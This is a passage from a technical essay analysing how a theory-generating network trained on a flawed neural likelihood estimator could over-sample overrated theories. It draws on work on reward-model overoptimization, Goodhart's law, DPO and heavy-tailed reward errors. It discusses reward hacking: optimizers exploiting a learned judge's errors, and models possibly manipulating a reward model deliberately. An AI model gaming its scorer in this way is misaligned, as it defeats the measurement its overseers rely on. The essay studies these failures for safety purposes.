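where L̂ is the estimated likelihood and L the true one. Adding this up over all possible draws gives p(h), because L̂ averages out to L. The sampler does favour lucky draws, but no theory is luckier than any other in the long run. Andrieu and Roberts compare this with a method that redraws both estimates at every step. Redrawing may look like the more careful option, but the method generally doesn't sample from the true posterior.

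A neural likelihood estimator with fixed weights makes the same error every time it scores a given theory, so an overestimate is never offset by later underestimates. The pseudo-marginal guarantee then fails, and the sampler converges to q, the posterior under the estimated likelihood, instead of the true posterior p.

A theory generator could also get its scores from fresh random draws at each training step. The trajectory balance loss is a squared difference of logarithms, so its minimum lies at the average of the log estimates. Most of the noise therefore averages out, but the logarithm keeps a downward bias of σ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the log estimates. If σ is 2 nats for one theory and another theory has an exact score, the first loses 2 nats relative to the second. The generator would learn to sample theories more often when their likelihoods are easy to estimate,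 even though every likelihood estimate is unbiased.

The Gaussian assumption is quite accurate for Monte Carlo errors on large datasets. Doucet and colleagues checked it on a model of daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index. With 40 days of data, large underestimates were more common than a Gaussian would predict and large overestimates were rarer. With 300 or 2,700 days, the fit was close. *Large Sample Asymptotics of the Pseudo-Marginal Method* (2018) proves that, under weak conditions, the error distribution approaches a Gaussian with constant mean and variance as the data accumulate. These results apply to errors from random draws, though, and a neural network's errors across theories don't have to be Gaussian. Heavier tails would make the shift larger.

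### How many theories there are

The shift of σ² can't be larger than the biggest error that any theory has. Suppose M theories have the same prior and the same true likelihood. The largest of M independent Gaussian errors is roughly σ × √(2 ln M) above the mean, which is less than σ² once σ exceeds √(2 ln M). Above that threshold, which is about 5.3 nats for a million theories, a few of the most overrated theories receive most of the probability.

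Physicists know this transition from the random energy model, which Derrida introduced to study spin glasses, a type of disordered magnet. The model has 2ⁿ configurations with independent random energies, and the probability of a configuration falls exponentially with its energy. At low enough temperatures, the system freezes into a few configurations with exceptionally low energy. *Exponential mixing time for the Davies dynamics* (2026) gives the freezing point as an inverse temperature of √(2 ln 2) when the energies have variance n. The standard deviation of the log-weights, σ, is the inverse temperature times √n, so with M = 2ⁿ the system freezes at σ = √(2 ln M). *A representation of Gibbs measure for the random energy model* starts from the same critical value and examines how many of the most probable configurations are needed to approximate the whole frozen distribution.

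*Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (Huang and Hanin, 2026) finds the same threshold in an unrelated problem where the energies are only approximately Gaussian. So the concentration probably doesn't depend on score errors being exactly Gaussian.

The generator loses much of its variety well below the threshold. With σ = 2, its distribution over a million equally good theories is about as concentrated as an even spread over 18,000 of them. Above the threshold, a simple measure of concentration is the chance that two independent samples are the same theory. *On the critical weight statistics of the Random Energy Model* describes how such quantities start from zero at the threshold and grow linearly just above it. In the limit of very many theories, this chance is 1 − √(2 ln M) / σ.

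Small errors on individual observations can push σ past the threshold. With 10,000 observations and an independent error of 0.1 nats on each, σ is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 nats, nearly twice the threshold for a million theories. Two samples would then be the same theory about 47% of the time, even though all million theories deserve the same probability. The theories sampled most often would be overrated by around 50 nats, about half the value the σ² formula gives for an unlimited supply of theories.

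Keeping σ = 10 below the threshold would take e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, equally good theories. A general language for theories can describe that many distinct theories in about 72 bits each, but few of them would fit the data equally well.

Score errors can also shift probability to bad theories because there are so many of them. Suppose one theory is right and a million others each trail it by 20 nats, so that together they have 0.2% of the true posterior. Suppose also that each theory's score has an independent Gaussian error with a mean of zero and σ = 4 nats. The right theory gets a single error, which is as likely to be negative as positive. Among the million others, about 1,350 get errors between 12 and 20 nats, and these account for most of the roughly 3,000-fold (e⁸) increase in the group's total weight. If the right theory's error is zero, the others together get about 86% of the probability,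 usually without any one of them scoring higher than the right theory.

A generator that can write a huge number of theories gives the estimator as many chances to make a large mistake. This is a problem for the optimistic reading of the second premise, that the generator is safe because each badly fitting theory is so unlikely.

### What more data fixes

The true difference in log-likelihood between two theories usually grows in proportion to the number of observations, n. Persistent errors also add up in proportion to n, while independent errors mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with √n. With enough data, the true difference therefore exceeds the independent errors, but it may not exceed the persistent ones.

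Suppose the right theory fits each observation 0.01 nats better than its rivals, and each rival's score has an independent error of 0.1 nats per observation. After 100 observations, the true gap and the typical error are both 1 nat. After 10,000, the gap is 100 nats and the error is 10. If the right theory's own score is exact, it takes only about 2,800 observations to outscore the most overrated of a million rivals, and fewer to outscore a single rival.

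As observations accumulate, a persistent error concentrates the generator's samples on the wrong theory if the error per observation is larger than the true gap in fit, and on the right theory if it is smaller. In the three-theory example with 1,000 observations, C fits each observation 0.006 nats worse than A, but the estimator overrates C by 0.008 nats per observation. With 10,000 observations of the same kind, C fits 60 nats worse than A in total, and the estimator overrates it by 80 nats. After subtracting 1.8 nats for C's lower prior, C leads by 18 nats, or about 80 million to one. If the persistent error were 0.004 nats per observation, C would instead trail A by about 22 nats.

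Keeping random error small also takes more computation as the data grow. Doucet and colleagues estimated their stock market likelihoods with a particle filter, which simulates many possible histories of the hidden volatility. To hold the variance of the estimated log-likelihood near 1, they used 4 particles for 40 days of data, 80 for 300 days and 700 for 2,700 days. The number of particles grew roughly in proportion to the data, and each particle had more days to simulate, so the computation per score grew roughly with the square of the amount of data. They recommend a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats when the sampler's efficiency with exact likelihoods is unknown. This target is for speed, since the pseudo-marginal method is exact at any noise level, whereas a generator scored by a fixed network would need errors that small for accuracy.

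### What the stability theorems guarantee

Several theorems limit how far a posterior can move when the likelihood is slightly wrong. Stuart and Teckentrup (2016), in *Posterior Consistency for Gaussian Process Approximations of Bayesian Posterior Distributions*, study the effect of replacing a slow simulation with a fast statistical approximation. They prove that the Hellinger distance between the true and approximate posteriors is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error in the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior. The Hellinger distance measures how different two distributions are; when it is small, every event has nearly the same probability under both. The theorem requires finitely many parameters with bounded ranges, a bounded relation between parameters and observations, and bounded approximation errors. It applies to any approximation that meets these conditions, not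 only Gaussian processes.

The constant does a lot of work in such results. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, writes it out for several measures of distance, assuming bounded likelihoods and a finite average log-likelihood under the prior. First rescale the likelihoods so that the best theory has a true likelihood of 1. Let W be the average true likelihood under the prior, and let u be the amount by which the highest estimated log-likelihood exceeds the highest true one, or zero if it doesn't. Then the change in the probability of any event is at most

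(eᵘ / W) × (average of |ε(h)| under the prior)

For the three theories, W is 0.71. If every score were within 0.05 nats of the truth, the bound would be about 0.07. With the 8-nat error on C, the average error under the prior is 0.8 nats and u is 2, so the bound is 8.3. That bound is useless because no probability can change by more than 1. The actual change is 0.51.

The problem is much worse for a theory generator, because W shrinks as the space of theories grows. If the best theory takes 100 bits to write down and no shorter theory fits nearly as well, W is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. The average error under the prior would have to be smaller than that for the bound to rule anything out. An overrated theory of the same length would barely change this average even if its score were 80 nats too high. Similarly, Sprungk observes that for continuous parameters, an arbitrarily small prior-averaged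 error can change which value fits best, so inference becomes more sensitive to errors as the data become more informative.

*Introduction To Gaussian Process Regression In Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2023) concludes that an approximation is good enough if it is accurate wherever the prior places significant mass. This is sensible for a physical model with a few parameters, but in a language with exponentially many theories, almost every specific theory, including the right one, has a negligible prior. The same work gives bounds that weight errors by the true posterior. In cases like C's, where the average error under the true posterior was only 0.003 nats, a large bound has to come from the constants.

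Limiting the largest score error limits how much the sampling probabilities can change, regardless of the prior. If every score error lies within b nats of zero, the odds of any event change by a factor of at most e²ᵇ. Its probability changes by at most tanh(b/2), which is 5 percentage points for b = 0.1 and 46 for b = 1. It is hard to show that the limit holds for every theory the generator could write, including ones unlike anything in the estimator's training data.

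Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, proves a result about GFlowNets specifically. Suppose someone adds small random noise to the reward of every finished object, with a mean of zero, the same variance v everywhere, and no correlation between objects. If the GFlowNet trains to convergence on these noisy rewards, the expected KL divergence from the correct distribution is at most

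(v / 2) × (1 / R_min² + S / R_total²)

where R_min is the smallest reward, R_total is the sum of all rewards and S is the number of objects.

Score errors in a likelihood estimator don't fit these assumptions well. They multiply the reward instead of adding to it, so an error of 8 nats changes a large reward by far more than a small one. They also tend to be similar for similar theories, and Yu lists this kind of correlation as a limitation. Even if the errors did fit, the bound would be very weak for posteriors because it depends on the smallest reward. In the three-theory example, C's correct reward is 0.00025 in the units used earlier, compared with 0.6 for A. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a bound of more than 800 nats.

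Yu's practical advice works poorly here for the same reason. Yu suggests scaling up all the rewards, which helps when the noise stays the same size, but a multiplicative error grows with the reward. Yu also suggests adding a small constant to every reward. Even with no score error, adding 0.01 to each of the three rewards would raise C from 0.03% to 1.4%. With exponentially many theories, the added constants would soon total more than the real rewards.

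### When training is imperfect

Real generators don't match their rewards exactly. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) tested GFlowNets on biochemical design problems small enough to list every possible object, so they could compare the samples with the correct distribution of rewards. The networks sampled too many low-reward objects. The average reward of their samples started well below the target and approached it very slowly, and in some cases was still below it after tens of thousands of training rounds.

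This kind of underfitting would somewhat reduce exploitation, because these networks sample high-reward objects too rarely and an overrated theory has a high estimated reward. The protection may be small. In earlier work that Shen and colleagues cite, the log-probability of a molecule rose by only 0.58 for each unit of log reward. If a generator multiplied all its log scores by 0.58, it would shrink the error but also the true gap that the error has to overcome. C would then get 45% of the probability with the 8-nat error, compared with 51% under perfect training. Without the error, it would get 0.8% instead of 0.03%.

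A generator may also miss an overrated theory. Shen and colleagues point out that a GFlowNet can train on only a tiny fraction of a large space. Suppose a generator currently matches the true posterior over A, B and C, and the estimator overrates C by 8 nats. Under the trajectory balance loss, the bracket for each theory is then −ε(h), so A and B have zero loss and C has a loss of 64. But the generator proposes C only about once in 2,900 samples, so the average loss is 0.02. Training looks almost finished, even though the distribution with zero loss gives C a probability of 51%. Once the generator does sample C, the large loss sharply raises C's probability and the generator proposes it more often, so longer training would move the generator further from the true posterior.

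Yu's analysis gives an idea of the delay by relating the number of samples needed to the largest ratio between the probability an object should have, given its reward, and the probability of visiting it during training. For C, that ratio is about 1,460. Exploring with flattened probabilities would reduce it and help the generator find both good and overrated theories.

Some overrated theories would be much easier to find, for example because they are short or use phrases that a pretrained language model already tends to produce. Overrated theories may also share a feature, such as the quoted lines of game text that appeared in many of the accepted hypotheses in Levy and colleagues' experiments. Since a GFlowNet generalises from the objects it has tried to similar ones, it could learn the shared feature from a few examples and then produce many theories that have it, possibly before it has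 found the right theory.

One of the improvements Shen and colleagues propose could speed this up. Their method trains on both new samples and objects found earlier, and draws a fixed share of the earlier objects from those with the highest rewards. Together with their other changes, this made training up to ten times more sample-efficient. Their rewards were correct by definition, so training on the highest-scoring objects could only help the network match the target. With a likelihood estimator, the highest-scoring theories would include a disproportionate number of overrated ones, and the generator would train on those most.

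## Sampling in proportion to a score, compared with maximizing it

Most known cases of exploitation come from systems trained to maximize a score. A GFlowNet is instead trained to sample theories with probability proportional to their reward, so an overrated theory gets only part of the probability and the rest is spread over the other theories. This is the main reply to the third premise, and much of it is already in the 2025 proposal.

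Bengio and colleagues liken ordinary maximum-likelihood training to reward maximization, and Bayesian training to reward matching. A matching method tries to find all the good solutions. A maximizer can end up with any one of them, because a network that believes a single good explanation does as well on the usual training objectives as one that keeps them all. They think finding all the solutions is especially valuable when an instruction is ambiguous. A system that keeps several readings of a safety rule can reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. A system that keeps only one reading may have kept the one with a loophole.

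They also describe how maximizing can fail. A world model trained by maximum likelihood is sometimes overconfident, and a policy optimized inside it can find "false treasures" that exist in the model but not in reality. Their remedy is a world model that represents its uncertainty about theories, using one network that generates many of them, unlike earlier work that put a probability distribution over a network's weights. A single likelihood estimator gives each theory only one score, which doesn't show whether the theory is a false treasure.

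In the example with theories A, B and C, if the estimator overrates C by 7 nats, C still scores slightly below A. A maximizer therefore picks A every time and the error does no harm, but a proportional sampler proposes C 28% of the time. At 8 nats, the maximizer always picks C, while the sampler proposes C 51% of the time and A or B the rest. So matching makes the effect of an error gradual, and the sampler keeps proposing the alternatives even after the error has given C the highest score.

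When there are many theories, sampling in proportion to the score can also make the typical proposal less overrated than maximizing does. If a million equally good theories have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the estimator overrates a maximizer's pick by about 10 nats and a proportional sampler's pick by 4 nats on average. But if the standard deviation is 10 nats, which is above the concentration threshold, both figures are around 50 nats.

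### One formula for both

Developers rarely maximize a learned score without any restraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train language models on people's preferences, they subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. Let r(x) be the score of output x, ref the reference distribution and q the distribution being trained. The objective is to maximize

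E_q[r(x)] − β × KL(q ‖ ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a target distribution

q*(x) = ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best q is q*. A perfectly trained maximizer with a KL penalty therefore samples from the reference distribution, reweighted by the exponential of the score.

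A posterior has the same form. The log-likelihood of n observations is a sum of n terms, which equals n times their average, r̄(h). This means that

posterior(h) ∝ prior(h) × e^(n × r̄(h)) = prior(h) × e^(r̄(h)/β), with β = 1/n

The prior corresponds to the reference model, and the average log-likelihood corresponds to the score. β is one divided by the number of observations, so it is 0.001 with 1,000 observations. Each new observation lowers β and moves the posterior closer to pure maximization. Learning should work this way if the scores are right, but it also makes sampling in proportion to the score less distinct from maximizing it.

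Under the formula, errors have the same effect in both settings. *GARDO* (2025), which covers image generators, notes that when two images have the same reference probability, their sampling probabilities differ by a factor of e^((r₁ − r₂)/β), whatever their real quality. If a flawed judge scores the worse image 0.1 higher and β is 0.03, the worse image comes up 28 times as often. Theory C overtook A in the same way, through a small error in its average log-likelihood.

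The two methods can share their training steps. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimizing the trajectory balance loss is equivalent, in terms of expected gradients, to minimizing the KL divergence from the network's distribution to the target. That divergence is the second term of the penalized objective, apart from the factor β. The equivalence assumes that the network trains on its own current samples, which a GFlowNet doesn't have to do.

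If the shared optimum is a spread-out distribution, it may seem odd that penalized maximizers so often collapse onto a few outputs in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for the case where a network can't represent the target exactly. It then has to settle for the nearest distribution it can represent, with nearness measured by

KL(q ‖ q*) = KL(q ‖ ref) − E_q[r(x)] / β + log Z

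When β is small, even a slight advantage in average reward outweighs any distance from the reference, so training tends toward a narrow distribution that scores well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the expected-reward objective itself, which a KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that training leads to sampling in proportion to reward even without a penalty.

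The first explanation also applies to a theory generator that trains on its own samples, because 1/β is then the number of observations. No network of practical size will represent a posterior over world theories exactly, so a generator could collapse onto a few high-scoring theories even though the full posterior would minimize its training loss.

### Overoptimization of learned judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far answers can be optimized against a learned judge before its scores become unreliable. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million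 to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

Gao and colleagues optimized against the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They measured how far each method moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence in nats. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

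The gold score rose at first and later fell. Two simple curves fitted it well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The gold score starts at zero for the original model. The constant a describes how quickly the score rises at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Each method has its own values of a and b. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, then found that it also fit data with n up to 60,000, which is about 10 nats from the original model.

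Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they could be optimized against further before the gold score fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. The KL divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score were almost the same for both. This is mildly reassuring about powerful theory generators, but Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that the trends could fail to hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

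Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the language model scored higher on its reward model at a given KL divergence, but its gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

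If a penalty works like early stopping, how much it helps depends on stopping at the right point. Developers of a language model can choose β by watching for the peak. For a theory generator, the definition of the posterior sets β to 1/n, and nothing ensures that the estimator's scores are still reliable at that strength. Staying near a language model's reference distribution also keeps the scores fairly accurate, because the reference typically produces the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. A theory generator's reference is the prior, which favours short theories, and a short theory can be just as unfamiliar to the likelihood estimator as a long one.

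Some methods for training on preferences use no separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model's own probabilities define an implicit score, β × log(q(x)/ref(x)), and training raises this score for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The experiments used Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged how often a model's summaries were better than those in the dataset.

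Win rates again rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. With a weak penalty, the models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a parabola in d fitted them about as well. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

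Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to answers that never appear in the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. Any model that gives these two answers the same probability has the lowest possible DPO loss, even if it gives almost all the probability to the third. In a toy version of language modelling, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

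A GFlowNet generator has some protection against this failure because it gets a score for every theory it samples. If it starts to produce a theory that scores badly, the training signal will push against that theory. The likelihood estimator may have no such protection, since its training data can leave its scores for unfamiliar theories almost unconstrained.

Rafailov and colleagues also found little or no relation between how accurately a DPO or SLiC model's implicit score ranked answers and how good the model's summaries were. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence to the contrary, as reward models with the same validation loss seemed to withstand optimization about equally well. A likelihood estimator's average test accuracy is therefore uncertain evidence of how reliable its scores will remain once a generator trains on them.

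### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the right amount of optimization depends on the number of preference comparisons. In their model, each possible response has an independent Gaussian gold score with standard deviation s. Someone compares m pairs of responses, and a fraction p of all responses is suitable for any given prompt. If the optimized distribution may be at most k nats from the original, they prove that the average gain in gold score is at most

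s × √(2 × min{k, log(1 + 2pm)})

Moving further from the original model allows a larger gain, but only up to a distance that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that distance, the comparisons provide no more information, so further optimization can't increase the maximum possible gain and may make the results worse.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on m comparisons, with m ranging from 600 to 300,000. They tested each judge on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the best gold score it could achieve at any strength of optimization. For the smallest judge, a straight line in √(log m) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score. A line in log m did nearly as well (99.0%), and lines in √m and m did much worse (80.3% and 57.1%). The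 advantage of √(log m) over log m was statistically significant only for the larger judges. Returns to data are low under either of the two best fits. For example, √(log m) is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

Aouad and colleagues then replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. A penalized maximizer or a reward matcher would produce this same distribution on that pool if its training were perfect. Even with this exact sampling, the peak gain still depended on the judge's data and followed the same law, with a nearly identical fit of 99.1% for the smallest judge. The fits describe only the shape of the relationship, so tilting could still reach a somewhat higher or lower peak than best-of-n.

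Taken literally, the formula is too pessimistic for a theory generator, because its model assumes that the score of one response gives no information about the score of another. It implies that a posterior concentrated on one 100-bit theory, which is 69 nats from the prior, would take more than 10²⁹ comparisons to support. But theories share parts, and an estimator can learn from this. It can also learn from any amount of simulated data, and from likelihoods instead of only preferences. The formula is more useful as a reminder that a generator that moves far from its prior needs an estimator that generalizes very well.

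### Two forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished several ways this happens, and Gao and colleagues use two of them to explain their curves.

In the regressional form, the score is the true quality plus independent noise. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for lucky noise. If both parts are Gaussian, the true quality of an item is expected to exceed the average by only a fraction of the amount by which its score does:

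Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means higher quality on average. Regressional errors make the gains from optimization smaller than they appear, but they can't make the gold score fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form, in which optimization leads to outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the judge keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The link between score and quality weakens, and can reverse.

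Regressional errors are a minor problem for someone who only wants a good theory. They are more serious for a posterior, which depends on the exact size of each score difference. Suppose true log-likelihoods vary between theories with a standard deviation of 10 nats, score errors have a standard deviation of 3 nats, and two theories with equal priors have scores 5 nats apart. The true gap then averages 4.6 nats with a standard deviation of 4.1, so the lower-scoring theory is actually better about 13% of the time. A generator that treats the scores as exact gives that theory less than 1% of the pair's probability.

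The size of the largest errors depends on where the generator samples. Kucharský and colleagues found that neural likelihood estimates can be extremely inaccurate for data unlike those the network was trained on. Proportional sampling doesn't keep a generator away from regions where this happens, because it favors any region where the prior times the estimated likelihood is high, whether or not the estimate is accurate.

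### When the errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results despite errors in the reward depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that its product with e^(tx) grows without limit for every positive t. A Gaussian is light-tailed.

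Their theorem applies when the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed. Some distributions then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. One can be built by making one kind of extremely high-scoring output slightly more common. For example, suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x² under the reference model, and another model raises the probability of an error above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵. The average error rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. If the reference probability were e⁻ˣ instead, raising it to 10⁻⁵ would give a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

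If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, the average score can therefore grow without limit while quality gets no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues don't think that training would necessarily find such a distribution, but the penalty does little to rule it out. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high quality.

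Kwa and colleagues looked at the score distributions of two reward models. One scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the other scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Both distributions looked roughly Gaussian, though the second model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but the texts they found were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are for preference models, and a likelihood estimator's errors could look quite different.

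For a theory generator, the reference distribution is the prior. If the data are discrete and the estimator outputs a proper probability for them, the estimated log-likelihood can't exceed zero. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe in their theorem. But even with this bound, an estimator could overrate a theory with a true log-likelihood of −10,000 by up to 10,000 nats. Estimated probability densities for continuous data have no upper limit, and neither do a classifier's log-odds.

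Sampling in proportion to reward also fails if the scores really are heavy-tailed. The average of e^score under the prior is then infinite, so the total reward over all theories is infinite too. No probability distribution is proportional to prior times estimated likelihood in that case, and a GFlowNet's estimate of the total, Z, has no finite value to converge to.

Even when everything is finite, exploiting some errors can raise a theory's estimated log-likelihood by more than it lowers the log of its prior. A phrase of 50 bits lowers the log of the prior by about 35 nats. If adding the phrase raises the estimated log-likelihood of every observation by 0.01 nats without improving the real fit, the total gain over 10,000 observations is 100 nats. With ten times as much data, the gain would be 1,000 nats, while the log of the prior would still fall by only 35. The quoted game text in Levy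 and colleagues' experiments may have worked like this.

The favourable theorem is unlikely to apply to theories, because log-likelihoods of discrete data have an upper limit and score errors probably aren't independent of how well a theory fits.

### Where sampling helps

In machine translation, for example, sampling avoids an error that maximizing brings out. Stahlberg and Byrne found that a translation model's most probable output is often an empty translation. Eikema and Aziz argued that this failure comes largely from choosing the most probable output, since samples from the same kind of model are usually sensible.

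This happens because a sentence has many acceptable translations. If a model gives the empty output a probability of 0.1% and divides the rest evenly among 100,000 good translations, each good translation gets about 0.001%. The empty output is then about 100 times as probable as any single good translation, so a perfect maximizer always returns it, while a sampler returns it on average once in 1,000 attempts.

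A theory generator would benefit in the same way if many good theories shared the probability and only a few bad ones were overrated. But it may benefit less than a translation model, for two reasons. First, a translation model trains on real translations, which directly pushes its samples to resemble them, whereas no one has samples from the true posterior over theories to train on. Second, plenty of data may leave only a handful of good theories in the posterior, so an overrated theory can take a much larger share of the samples.

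FlowRL applies reward matching to mathematics and programming problems. Its target is the reference model's distribution times the exponential of the reward, the same formula as for penalized maximization. With a 32-billion-parameter language model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, two standard reward-maximizing methods. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 35.6%, 32.0% and 32.5%, respectively. FlowRL also beat both methods on three programming benchmarks, but at each model size both beat it on one of the mathematics benchmarks. On competition problems, GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as diverse as PPO's.

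These experiments show that matching can be practical for language models and can preserve variety. They don't test whether matching makes a model less likely to exploit a flawed judge's errors, because the reward depended on the outcome of each attempt, such as whether the answer was correct.

FlowRL's solutions could be 8,000 tokens long, which made the trajectory balance loss unstable because the log-probability of a text is a sum over all its tokens. Zhu and colleagues therefore divided the log-probabilities by the length of the text. With that change, zero loss no longer means sampling in exact proportion to the original target, since the reward counts for more in longer texts. A theory generator that samples from a posterior with a length-based prior would need to correct for this.

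In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test with image generators. They compared a matching method with several maximizers, including Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. In one experiment, the only reward was GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image contains what the prompt describes in the right combination. They then scored the images with three learned models of human preference that were not used in training.

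| Method | GenEval (the reward) | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.647 | 0.301 | 1.099 | 22.301 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.943 | 0.285 | 1.078 | 22.097 |
| TMPO | 0.949 | 0.306 | 1.159 | 22.901 |

Flow-GRPO raised the reward but lowered all three other scores, as one would expect if it exploited the check at the expense of general quality. TMPO got a slightly higher reward and improved all three. When the reward was legible text, TMPO improved two of the other scores and lowered one slightly, while Flow-GRPO lowered all three. When the reward was PickScore itself, the two methods had similar results, with TMPO slightly better on ImageReward and slightly worse on HPS-v2.1.

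This is encouraging evidence for matching, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from matching itself. In theory, the optimum of a penalized maximizer is also a spread-out distribution. TMPO differs in its training, which compares 27 images from the same prompt and strongly penalizes the generator for giving too little probability to any image that should have a substantial share. It also leaves the reference model out of its target and increases the strength of the reward during training. A variant that matched rewards at each separate step did worse than Flow-GRPO on all three preference scores when trained on PickScore. The outside scores come from learned judges, which have their own errors, and Li and colleagues say that the reward model limits the quality of the target.

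Overrating a theory is also more serious than overrating an image. An image generator that samples in proportion to a score can still be useful if it gives a flawed image a moderate share of its samples, because its users also want variety. In a posterior, the probabilities are the result, so giving 28% to a theory that deserves 0.03% is a serious error even if other theories keep some probability.

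### A score with a right answer

Likelihoods have a clear advantage over preference scores because, once a theory has a definite meaning and the data are fixed, its likelihood is a mathematical quantity and the score error is an ordinary numerical error. When comparing two answers, people may disagree about which is better, or choose the one that merely looks better. Gao and colleagues could measure overoptimization of preference scores only by treating another learned model as the truth, and they acknowledge that this leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

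This lets researchers set the strength of optimization by measurement. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) limits reward hacking in language models by choosing the sampling weights that give the best results under a gold reward on a small set of inputs. For mathematics problems, reference answers can replace the gold reward. For theories, researchers could use exact likelihoods where a formula exists and very accurate numerical estimates elsewhere. For example, they could repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment on small causal diagrams and plot the true log-likelihood of the sampled theories as the generator trains on an estimate.

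Exact likelihoods are practical to compute only for theories that don't need an estimator. An estimator that is accurate on small diagrams may make quite different errors on broad theories with many unstated variables.

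## Retraining the estimator on proposed theories, and the comparison with GANs

Developers could compute the true likelihoods of some of the theories the generator proposes and retrain the likelihood estimator on the results. If retraining corrected the estimator's overestimates faster than the generator found new ones, it would remove the excess probability, and the fourth premise would be false.

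Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, also retrain a judge on what a generator produces. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014. A generator G turns random noise z into an image, and a judge D outputs the probability that an image is real rather than generated. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real images x and the second is over noise. As in neural ratio estimation, the best possible judge's log-odds equal the log of a ratio, here the image's probability among real images divided by its probability among generated ones. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) calls this use of a classifier the density ratio trick. If the generator matches the distribution of real images exactly, the ratio is one everywhere and the judge can only guess.

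Comparisons with GANs tend to conflate three features, each of which a system can have without the others. In a GAN, the generator is trained to raise the judge's score, it receives the judge's gradient (the direction in which to change an image to raise the score), and the judge keeps retraining on the generator's output.

| System | Does the generator or search try to raise the score? | Does it use the judge's gradient? | Does the judge retrain on the output? |
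|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search for adversarial examples | Yes | Usually | No |
| Language model with a fixed reward model | Yes | No | No |
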